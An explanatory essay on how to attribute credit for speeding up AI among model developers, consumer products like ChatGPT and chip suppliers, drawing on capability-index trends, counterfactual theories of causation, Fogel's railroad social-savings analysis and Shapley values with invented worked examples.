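# Who sped up AI: attributing credit among developers, consumer products and hardware suppliers

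## What speeding up AI means, and who is said to have done it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Since 2022, its best-known products have run on large language models, programs that can converse, answer questions and write software after training on enormous amounts of text. These models have improved quickly, and the question of who sped them up has three common answers.

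One answer is that the companies that design and train the models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sped up AI. Another is that ChatGPT did, because the chatbot's success after OpenAI opened it to the public in November 2022 drew in customers, investors and rivals who would otherwise have stayed away. The third is that Nvidia did, because its chips perform much of the arithmetic that training requires. "Credit" here means causal contribution, whether one welcomes faster AI or regrets it.

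### One causal chain

All three answers can be true, because the actors are part of one causal chain. Products bring in revenue and attract investment by raising expectations of future revenue. Developers spend the money on chips or on renting data centres full of them. The chips supply the computing power that developers use to train more capable models, and these make better products, which bring in more revenue.

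There is some evidence for each link. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls the money side a flywheel, in which more revenue means more money for computing power. By his count, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, report that chip supply has grown too, with the AI computing capacity added each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of that rise came from Broadcom rather than Nvidia. Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in a single quarter.

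OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how chips lead to capability. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a model to predict a large body of text, and then applies further techniques to draw out the abilities the model has acquired. Developers clearly believe that this works. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investments as a bet that computing power will continue to matter.

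These figures don't settle who deserves the credit. Better models raise revenue, which partly drives further improvement, so the two would rise together whichever was harder to achieve. Money for chips can also come from outside this loop. A rich company can use money from an older business, and an investor can pay years before any product earns money. How much the early products mattered therefore depends on how much of that outside money would have come anyway.

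### Compute, efficiency and the frontier

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. For a language model, the usual estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

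The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include a worked estimate of the training compute for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main stage of training took $6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Later stages bring the total to about $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Epoch had far less information about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It estimates that GPT-4's training took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, with a 90% interval from $0.8 \times 10^{25}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{25}$.

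DeepSeek-V3 took roughly a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, yet it scores higher on Epoch's general index of capability, at 133 against 126. Its method had greater *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning that it needed less training compute to reach a given level of performance. "Method" here covers everything except the amount of arithmetic, including better training text.

*Effective compute* puts the two quantities together. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date:

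$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{efficiency gain}$$

DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well as a run of $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would have done with GPT-4's methods. Relative to those methods, its effective compute was therefore at least that large, and the efficiency gain was at least sixfold. This estimate is rough, since the gain falls to about 2.4-fold at the low end of the interval for GPT-4's training compute. Credit is hard to assign from effective compute alone, because the same rise can come from chip suppliers, who mainly increase training compute, or from researchers whose better methods increase efficiency.

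A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. The label moves. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), GPT-4 was alone at the top from early 2023 to early 2024, and twenty different models have held the lead since, all of them from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Some 180 models now surpass GPT-4 as it was at release. A company that catches up with the leaders can thus do a great deal to spread AI without moving the frontier at all, at least directly. (It may still push the leaders to hurry.)

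### A higher level or a faster rate

"Speeding up" can mean that AI reached a higher level of capability by some date, or that it began to improve at a faster rate. If the best models gain 14 points a year on some scale, a one-off jump of 7 points brings every later milestone forward by six months. With a faster rate, the time saved grows with the size of the gain. A gain of 30 points takes 3.6 years at 8.3 points a year but 1.9 years at 15.5, which saves 1.7 years, and a gain of 60 points saves twice as much.

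Those last two rates are real estimates, from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index exists because single benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) wear out. A benchmark that separated the models of 2021 is too easy for those of 2025, and a hard new one would have given all the old models zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method for joining benchmarks together. They assume that each model $m$ has one capability $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The expected score is then

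$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results at once, which in the paper meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test become comparable as long as other models link their tests.

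The resulting numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

In December 2025 Epoch AI used the index to test whether progress had sped up. It selected the 17 models that had set a new record from 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The second rate is 1.85 times the first, which Epoch's headline reports as a 90% acceleration. When the data were randomly resampled, two lines fitted better than one in about 90% of the samples by one standard criterion and in about 80% by a stricter one.

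Epoch's finding that AI progress sped up is fairly solid, but its estimates of how much and when are imprecise. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The interval for when it began runs from March 2023, days after the release of GPT-4, to August 2024, which is too wide to identify one product, chip or training method as the cause. Epoch also did not compare its bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which would have no turning point to explain.

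Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted results it had not been fitted to. On three of the measures, the best fit was two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model in September 2024. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in capability, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a test that allows models only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch points out that the gains cluster in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

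Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart and colleagues report the latest score at hand, 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The trend line gives 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Six points above trend is about five months' progress at the current rate, but one model at the edge of the interval is not enough to tell whether the rate has risen again or there has been a one-time jump in the level. The record may already have been beaten, since TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Google and OpenAI in the following days.

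A more basic objection to all of these numbers is that the spacing of the index comes from the assumptions of its statistical model. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A different but equally defensible spacing could therefore straighten the bend of 2024 or sharpen it. This seems right, and it is a reason not to rely on the exact ratio. It is a weaker objection to the claim that something changed, because Epoch also found a bend of about 40% in October 2024 in a quite different measure, the length of task that a model can complete. The testing organisation METR expresses that length in human working time.

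### What a claim of credit has to specify

The claim that Nvidia sped up AI can be tested only if someone specifies an outcome, a period, and an alternative to compare with what actually happened.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about what sped up AI. On the Epoch index, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scores 153, a very large gain. Pachocki's essay instead proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The commentator Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the same two models differed little in perplexity, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from what it did after the initial training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's perplexity graph is an artefact of measurement, but Zvi doubts this.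 If the graph is roughly right, someone who credits larger training runs and someone who credits better later-stage training will each find a measure that supports their view.

Which developer leads also depends on the outcome chosen. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the index's mathematics tests but 164 on its software tests, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Benchmarks of any kind may be the wrong outcome for someone who cares about useful work, because an actor could have raised scores a lot while doing rather little for the economy. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

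The choice of period matters just as much. GPT-4 scored 126.2 at its release in March 2023, and thirteen months later the best score was 127.6. Anyone who judged ChatGPT's effect by the frontier scores of that year would conclude that it had done nothing, or had even slowed progress. From September 2024, however, the best score rose by 14 points a year. It takes time to turn money into data centres and then into models, so a short period will tend to miss whatever a product or a chip supplier contributed through investment.

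A claim about who sped up AI also depends on the alternative, or *counterfactual*, which is the course events would have taken had one thing been different. ChatGPT mattered enormously compared with a world in which no company released a chatbot before 2030, but it may have mattered little compared with one in which a rival released a similar chatbot three months later than OpenAI did. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions. For Nvidia, the alternative might be no suitable chips at all, or somewhat worse chips from another supplier. A complete claim, specific enough to dispute and check against evidence, would be something like this (the number is invented): because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 instead of waiting for a rival to go first, the best index score at the end of 2025 was two points higher than it would have been.

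### Contribution, praise and profit

An actor's causal contribution to the pace of AI does not depend on what it intended, what it could foresee, what choices it had, or whether the result was good, all of which matter for praise and blame. A company that designed a chip for video games contributed as much to a training run as one that designed the same chip for AI. A developer who carelessly released a dangerous model may deserve blame even if the release barely affected the pace of AI because a competitor would have released an equivalent model the same week. Two people can therefore agree on the size of an actor's effect but disagree about whether the actor deserves praise or blame for it.

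Profit is also a poor guide to who sped up AI, although it is easier to find than an estimate of what would have happened without a given company. A firm's earnings depend on how scarce its product is and how much customers will pay for it. A dominant supplier can earn very large sums during a shortage even if, without it, other suppliers would have filled most of the gap within a year or two. Competition, on the other hand, reduces earnings. Todd observes that AI services are probably priced below their value to users, because open-source models force prices down. Researchers who publish a better training method may earn nothing from it, even though every developer who adopts it gets more capability out of the same chips.

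## Measuring one actor's effect: how much later would progress have come?

Any estimate of an actor's contribution compares what happened with a course of events that nobody observed. The usual tool is the *but-for test*, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis built the best-known theory of this kind in his 1973 paper "Causation". He thought of a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001).

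The test also gives a number, the actor's *but-for contribution*, which is the actual outcome minus what the outcome would have been if only that actor had been absent. In the invented claim about ChatGPT, this is two index points.

Lewis's rule for imagining history without an event is to keep everything as it was until just before the event, remove the event, and let things run on from there. For ChatGPT, this means keeping the technology that existed in November 2022 and removing only the release. Without the rule, one could argue that a barometer's fall causes the storm that follows, because if it had not fallen, the air pressure would have been high and no storm would have come. One could likewise credit OpenAI with every chatbot in the world, by arguing that it would have held ChatGPT back only if the technology had not worked, in which case no rival could have launched a chatbot either.

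### When someone else stood ready

The but-for test fails when a second actor would have brought about the same result. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One shoots and kills him, and the other holds his fire when he sees her pull the trigger. She clearly caused the dictator's death, even though he would have died without her. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. A company that shelves its own product because a competitor released one first is like the assassin who held his fire.

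Lewis's first remedy was to look for a chain of smaller steps. The bullet in mid-air depends on the woman who fired it, and the death depends on the bullet, since by then her partner has already decided not to shoot. This remedy doesn't help when the backup never stops. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives a moment earlier. If her rock vanished halfway there, the bottle would still shatter, because Billy's rock is on its way too. Races between AI developers look more like this case than the assassins' case, since rivals usually keep working until someone has won. Even where we can find a chain, it shows only that the actor was a cause, not how much the actor mattered.

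In *overdetermination*, two causes are each enough to produce an effect and neither acts before the other, as when two fatal bullets strike someone at the same instant. The victim would have died even if only one shooter had fired, so by the but-for test neither shooter killed him. Lewis set these cases aside because people have no clear opinion about them. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many other philosophers count them as counterexamples to the test.

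Asking "how much later?" instead of "whether?" avoids most of these problems. Lewis himself came to accept a version of this idea in *Causation as Influence* (2004). Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later, whereas Billy's throw made no difference to the time. Lewis credits the philosopher L. A. Paul with the amended test, on which one event depends on another if, without the other, it would have happened later or not at all. His other example is the hanging of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly. Kelly would have died eventually anyway, but it would be silly to conclude that the hanging did not cause his death. Advanced AI is a similar case for anyone who thinks it would have come eventually. They will nearly always say that a given company was not necessary, and they learn nothing about the company from that answer.

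Philosophers have objected that the amended test lets in too many causes. It would count a distant planet that pulls very slightly on Suzy's rock, or a heavy dinner that slows a poison and so changes the time of death. Lewis replied that such influences are matters of degree, and that we may ignore the tiny ones just as we call a box empty when it has a little dust in it. His reply only partly explains what we mean by "cause", since Suzy's own effect may be tiny too. But it is enough for measurement, because we can give an actor who brought AI forward by an hour an hour's credit.

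The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a different difficulty. In his example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. By common sense, the rain caused the delay but not the fire. This is not a problem for measuring who sped up AI, because the aim is to find the change in timing. The example also shows that contributions can be negative. A company that tied up scarce researchers on a dead end, for instance, might well have slowed AI down. Both Lewis and Paul wanted to treat events that delay an outcome the same way as events that hasten it.

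Asking how much later progress would have come still leaves a few cases unresolved. If two developers release equivalent models on the same day, removing either one delays nothing, though removing both might delay progress by a year. Lewis also describes a Major and a Sergeant who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the Major because he outranks the Sergeant, but they would have advanced just as soon if he had said nothing. Removing one actor at a time always gives a delay of zero in such cases, so they require a way to divide credit for a joint result.

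### From a boost to a date

The *date shift* is how much earlier a given level of AI capability arrives because of an actor. It has a simple formula when growth is steady. Suppose effective compute starts at $E_0$ and grows by a factor $g$ each year, so that after $t$ years it is $E_0\,g^{t}$. It reaches some level $L$ after

$$t_L = \frac{\ln (L/E_0)}{\ln g}$$

years. Now suppose an actor makes effective compute $m$ times as large at every date, without changing the growth rate. The same level arrives after $\ln\!\big(L/(mE_0)\big)/\ln g$ years, and subtracting this from $t_L$ gives

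$$\text{date shift} = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}.$$

Both $L$ and $E_0$ cancel, so every later level arrives earlier by the same amount. That amount is the number of years ordinary growth takes to multiply effective compute by $m$.

With fivefold growth a year, a round figure chosen for illustration, a lasting boost of 5% gives $\ln 1.05/\ln 5 \approx 0.030$ years, or about 11 days. A doubling gives about 5 months. The answer depends heavily on how fast the field was moving anyway:

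| Lasting boost | Growth of 2× a year | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% more | 26 days | 11 days | 8 days |
| Doubling | 12 months | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Tenfold | 40 months | 17 months | 12 months |

Because the field grows so fast, contributions that would be impressive in most industries bring progress forward by very little. A supplier that adds a twentieth to everyone's computing power has made a huge commercial contribution, but has brought AI forward by less than two weeks. The table also implies that a contribution's measured effect can change in hindsight. If growth later slows from fivefold to twofold a year, a doubling made before the slowdown brings the levels reached afterwards forward by a year instead of five months.

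An actor who instead raises the growth rate brings later levels of progress forward by more than earlier ones, as with points on Epoch's index. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a thousandfold rise takes $\ln 1000/\ln 4 \approx 4.98$ years. At fivefold a year it takes 4.29 years, about 8 months less. For a millionfold rise, the difference is nearly 17 months.

Higher growth rates seldom last forever. If an actor raises annual growth from fourfold to fivefold for two years, and growth then returns to fourfold, effective compute ends up $(5/4)^2 \approx 1.56$ times as large as it would have been. From then on the formula for a lasting boost applies, and every later level arrives about 4 months early ($\ln 1.56/\ln 4 \approx 0.32$ years). So a claim that a company "accelerated the growth of compute" is incomplete without a duration.

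All of this assumes that capability follows effective compute and that growth is smooth, but real progress is uneven. Five per cent more chips may let a developer start a training run a few months earlier, or may change nothing if the next model is delayed by a lack of buildings or power. The boost also has to come from additional chips, not just earlier purchases. A company that buys chips in January instead of June is ahead of where it would have been for only five months.

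### When the lead runs out

That last case matters a lot for product launches. Suppose a developer releases a model three months before a rival would have released an equally good one. If the next generation depends on chips and data centres that everyone had already ordered, it arrives on the same date either way. The date shift is then three months for the first model's level of capability and zero for any later level.

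An early release can do more if it changes what others do while the lead lasts, for instance by persuading investors to spend. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product raises growth from fourfold to fivefold a year, and that without it a rival's product would have had exactly the same effect half a year later. Growth is fivefold in both worlds in the end. The only difference is half a year spent at the lower rate, which leaves effective compute $(5/4)^{0.5} \approx 1.12$ times as large as it would have been. Every later level comes forward by about 25 days. In general, if the substitute would have come $s$ years later, and growth rises from $g_0$ to $g_1$, then

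$$\text{date shift} = s\left(1 - \frac{\ln g_0}{\ln g_1}\right).$$

The delay is less than $s$ as long as effective compute would have kept growing in the meantime. If an actor's substitute was six months away and would have set off the same boom, the actor cannot have brought AI forward by more than six months, however large the boom was.

That proviso can fail, because a more cautious company might have launched its product quietly, or to a few business customers, and drawn far less attention. The delay would then be longer than $s$. It could also be shorter, since investors who came in late might have spent faster to catch up, using chips and research that had piled up in the meantime. For ChatGPT, then, one has to estimate both when the substitute would have come and what effect it would have had.

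### Judging replaceability

*Replaceability* is how much of an actor's work others would have done without it, and how soon. It can't be measured directly, and the indirect evidence has biases.

The best evidence of what would have come next is usually a rival project that was already under way, such as a working prototype in another company's laboratory, especially if dated records show its progress and plans for its release. Projects that started later are much weaker evidence, because they may have been responses to the actor. Lewis's rule excludes them from the counterfactual unless there is a separate reason to expect them. The opposite error is to ignore rivals who gave up. Like the assassin who held his fire, a company may have dropped a promising project only because someone else finished first, and such projects leave little trace in the record.

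Near-simultaneous discovery is a second source of evidence. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. Robert Merton, also a sociologist, names historians, inventors, lawyers and engineers among those who had pointed out the pattern over the previous century and a half (Merton 1963). In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", which more than one person would have made, and that the discoveries made only once need a special explanation.

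*Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, the English scientist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. This comes unusually close to observing a counterfactual, because later scientists worked as if he had never made those discoveries.

Merton was probably right that a list of known multiples understates how replaceable discoverers are, because once someone publishes a result, others who were close to it have a reason to stop. But his hypothesis is hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a discovery made once would eventually have been made again. It also ignores how long the repeat would take, which matters most here. A discovery repeated after thirty years counts as a multiple just as one repeated after thirty days does, even though the delay is several hundred times longer.

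The speed of imitation can at least be dated. GPT-4, for example, had no equal for about a year. That year is an uncertain estimate of how far behind AI would have been without it. It may be too short, because rivals knew that such a model was possible and roughly what it could do, and without GPT-4 they might have taken longer. But it may also be too long, because a rival that has been beaten to release may skip a merely equal model and wait until it has a better one. Imitation within weeks is stronger evidence, because even a large correction then leaves a fairly short delay.

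The number of rivals matters as well as their speed. Suppose each rival has the same constant chance of succeeding in any given month and would need another two years on average. If the leader drops out and one rival remains, the expected wait is 24 months. If four remain, the expected wait for the first success is only 6 months. This calculation assumes the rivals' chances are independent, but in AI they mostly aren't, since developers buy similar chips, read the same papers and raise money from investors with similar moods. If one shared obstacle was holding everybody up, four rivals are hardly better than one, and the actor who removed the obstacle deserves much more credit than the number of competitors would suggest.

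### What America would have done without railroads

Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) is the model study of replaceability. Fogel pointed out that the dominance of railroads in American transport by the late nineteenth century did not prove that the country's growth had depended on them, although historians had generally concluded that it did. If railroads had been only slightly cheaper than canals, and just as good in other ways, shippers would all have switched to them and the country would have gained almost nothing.

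He therefore measured the *social saving*. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines this as the extra amount society would have had to pay, without an innovation, to do what it did with it. In symbols,

$$\text{social saving} = (P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}})\times Q_{\text{new}},$$

where $P$ is the price with the old or the new technology and $Q_{\text{new}}$ is the quantity people used once they had the new one. If a million people pay \$8 for something that used to cost \$10, the social saving is \$2 million.

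The measured effect depends heavily on the alternative used for comparison. Fogel found that the railroads of 1890 saved more than a third of national income compared with horse-drawn wagons. But the next-best transport for much of this traffic was water. Leunig puts the saving over canals at only about 1% of national income for farm goods shipped between regions. The economic historian Lance Davis puts it at 0.6% in a review essay on Fogel's book.

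Fogel worked out in detail how freight would have moved without railroads. For trade between regions, he compared the costs of rail and water on a sample of 30 routes out of 825, adding the hidden costs of water transport, such as lost cargoes, slow journeys and canals that froze in winter. For trade within regions, he used detailed terrain maps to work out which canals people would have dug if there had been no railroads, and identified 37, totaling about 5,000 miles. He estimated that railroads' savings on all freight, excluding passengers, were at most 4.7% of the country's output in 1890.

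Heavy use of a railroad line was a poor guide to its value. Albert Fishlow, who studied an earlier period in the same way, found that the busy trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the total saving, because most of them ran where there were already good canals. The valuable lines were those that replaced wagons. A chip's market share may likewise be a poor guide to its contribution to AI.

Davis restates Fogel's conclusion as a date shift. Without railroads, he writes, Americans would have reached on 31 March 1890 the income per head that they actually had on 1 January. This is a lovely way to put it, but it does not fit the 4.7% figure. By the formula above, a loss of 4.7% equals three months' growth only if the economy is growing by more than 20% a year. At 4% a year, it equals about fifteen months. Davis's three months would fit a loss of about 1%, which is the size of Fogel's estimates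 for single parts of the farm trade. (In a quantity that grows fivefold a year, a 4.7% loss would be made up in eleven days.)

One objection to the social saving is that it is too high. It assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the old price, when they would have shipped less. Leunig calculates that if the price falls to a tenth, and demand responds in proportion, users gain only 26% of the social saving. Fogel accepted the point, but he only wanted an upper limit. If even an exaggerated figure was small, railroads were not indispensable. The same calculation for AI chips would need far more care. Nobody would have paid for today's training runs at the prices of ten years ago, so multiplying the amount of computing done today by the old price gives an absurdly large saving.

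The more damaging objection is that the social saving can also be too low, because it leaves out what railroads made possible in other industries. The economist Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport let other firms grow, and that if their costs fell as they grew, the total benefit might be ten times the social saving. Leunig agrees in principle but notes that David gave no examples or estimate. His own example is the retailer Sears, whose 786-page mail-order catalogue of 1897 depended on delivering huge numbers of parcels quickly and reliably.

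Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) have since estimated an effect of this kind in *Growth Off the Rails*. They used census records of manufacturing to compare counties whose access to markets improved a lot as the railroad network spread with counties where it improved less. Output rose where access improved, and it rose by more than the cost of the extra materials, labour and capital, because factories had been using less of these than was worthwhile. Monopoly pricing and difficulty in borrowing may explain why. Using a model of the whole economy, they calculated that American productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5% lower without railroads, in addition to the 2.7% loss from higher transport costs that they take from Fogel. The total is about three times his estimate. They also found that Fogel's extra canals would have made up only a small share of the loss.

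Their comparison between counties is good evidence that railroads had effects beyond cheaper freight, but the national total depends on the model and on what one holds fixed. The 5.5% loss assumes that the United States would have had the same population without railroads. If fewer immigrants would have come, leaving the population smaller but workers no worse off, the loss rises to 27%. Estimates for AI involve a similar choice. Without a particular chip supplier or hit product, researchers and investors might have stayed in the field and found an alternative, or they might have gone to work on something else. An estimate that assumes they all would have stayed will give a much shorter delay than one that allows them to leave.

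## Dividing credit when several actors were needed

A developer, a product and a chip supplier may all have been necessary for the same progress. If so, removing any one of them would have prevented all of it. It is correct to say that all of the progress depended on each of them, but adding the three contributions together would count the same progress three times.

Here is an invented case. A developer, a consumer product and a hardware supplier together bring some level of AI capability forward by 12 months, compared with a world in which all three are missing and slower rivals do the work. Suppose we also know how many months each smaller combination would have gained:

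| Who is present | Months gained |
|---|---|
| Developer only | 2 |
| Product only | 0 |
| Hardware only | 1 |
| Developer and product | 4 |
| Developer and hardware | 8 |
| Product and hardware | 1 |
| All three | 12 |

Without the developer, the product doesn't speed up AI at all because it has no good model to offer, but the hardware still speeds it up by a month because weaker developers can use it too.

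Each actor's but-for contribution is 12 months minus what the other two would have gained without it. This comes to $12-1=11$ months for the developer, $12-8=4$ for the product and $12-4=8$ for the hardware. The total is 23 months, almost twice the 12 months the three achieved together.

### Counting joint gains more than once

The excess comes from gains that needed more than one actor. The developer alone gains 2 months and the hardware alone gains 1, which makes 3. Together they gain 8 months, 5 more than they would separately. The developer and the product together gain 2 more than they would separately. That accounts for 10 months (3 + 5 + 2), and the last 2 require all three actors.

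Removing the developer loses the developer's own 2 months and also every joint gain, since all of them needed the developer. Removing the hardware loses some of the same joint gains again. Adding up the but-for contributions therefore counts each two-way gain twice and the three-way gain three times:

$$3 + 2\times(5+2) + 3\times 2 = 23.$$

Someone who says the developer was responsible for 92% of the speed-up (11 of 12 months) doesn't contradict someone who says the hardware supplier was responsible for 67% (8 of 12), though they may think they disagree. Each has correctly worked out what would have happened without a different actor.

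The sum can also be too small, because some actors could have replaced one another. In *Shapley values* (2019), the researcher Nuño Sempere gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so each has a but-for contribution of zero. Sempere also imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and make it freely available. If the first copy does all the harm, none of the ten individually made a difference, although together they caused all of it.

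AI progress requires both models and chips, while rival developers can partly replace each other. Adding up the progress that would have been lost without each actor can therefore give a total that is far too high or far too low.

### Whether a true share exists

There may be no correct way to divide the 12 months. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) argued that there is none when causes interact. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks each man laid. But suppose one man makes the mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying. Measuring how much of the wall is mortar and how much is brick would then be an absurd way to compare what each man contributed. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

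In the invented case, 9 of the 12 months are like the wall built with one man's mortar and the other's bricks. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports that Lewontin's view became widely accepted for single cases like this.

Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by using a statistical method called analysis of variance. They asked how much of the variation in height among many people was associated with differences in their genes, rather than what made one person tall. Lewontin objected that this is a different question, and that the answer depends on which people they study. If everyone in a population has the same version of a gene, that gene explains none of the variation, however important it is for growth.

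Comparisons between AI models have the same weakness. If the leading developers all train on similar chips, the chips will account for little of the difference between their models, even if none of those models could exist without them.

Causes that interact differ from causes that add up. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), starts with a particle that both gravity and electricity are accelerating. It makes sense to ask which contributes more, because Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add. We can't calculate the developer's contribution separately like this in the invented case, because the developer adds 2 months if the other actors are absent and 11 if they are present. But even if no fact settles how much the developer *contributed*, we can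 still say what *difference* the developer made if we specify which other actors were present.

I think this argument holds only to the extent that the contributions interact. If joint gains had made up 1 month of the 12, there would be little to argue about. Some interactions also disappear on a different scale. If chips double training compute and better methods triple algorithmic efficiency, effective compute grows sixfold, and it is unclear how much of that growth is due to the chips. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add, with chips accounting for 39% ($\ln 2/\ln 6$) and methods for 61%. This works for measured inputs that vary independently, but it does not divide credit between a developer and a product whose revenue paid for the developer's chips.

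### The Shapley value

Even if there is no fact to discover about each actor's share, people may need a rule for dividing the total. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known one in 1953. Under his rule, each actor gets credit for what it would add if the actors joined one at a time, averaged over every possible order. This average is the actor's *Shapley value*.

Three actors can join in six orders:

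| Order of joining | Developer | Product | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, product, hardware | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Developer, hardware, product | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Product, developer, hardware | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Product, hardware, developer | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Hardware, developer, product | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Hardware, product, developer | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **6.17** | **1.67** | **4.17** |

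Every row adds up to 12, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

For $n$ actors, write $N$ for the whole set and $v(S)$ for what a group $S$ would achieve on its own. The Shapley value of actor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. There is also a shortcut. The Shapley value divides each joint gain equally among the actors it needed, so the developer gets its own 2 months, half of the 5 gained with the hardware, half of the 2 gained with the product, and a third of the final 2:

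$$2 + \tfrac{5}{2} + \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 6.17.$$

The usual argument for this rule is that it is the only one with four properties, or axioms, which Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, lists:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to what the whole group achieved.
- *Symmetry*: two actors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- *Null player*: an actor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
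- *Linearity*: if two separate projects count as one, each actor's share of the combined project is the sum of its shares of the two.

Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, which follows from efficiency and symmetry alone. In the GPT-2 example, each of the ten people gets a tenth of the responsibility for the harm.

Linearity is harder to defend as a matter of fairness, but it does a lot of the work. Suppose we instead divided the 12 months in proportion to the but-for contributions of 11, 4 and 8. The developer would get 5.74 months, the product 2.09 and the hardware 4.17. This rule satisfies the first three axioms whenever at least one but-for contribution is above zero, and to many people it would look perfectly reasonable. It raises the product's share by a quarter. (It breaks down completely for Newton and Leibniz, where there is nothing to be in proportion to.)

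A more practical difficulty is the number of estimates the Shapley value requires. A but-for estimate compares the actual world with one alternative, but the Shapley value needs an estimate for every combination of actors, and ten actors have 1,024 combinations. Some of these are so different from the actual world that they are hard to estimate. For example, it is hard to know what a chatbot company would have achieved if no developer had been able to build a good model.

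*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes a similar problem in machine learning, where researchers use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. Most algorithms for doing this treat the inputs as independent, so they give weight to combinations that may be impossible. Anyone who applies Shapley values to data about AI models has to watch for the same problem.

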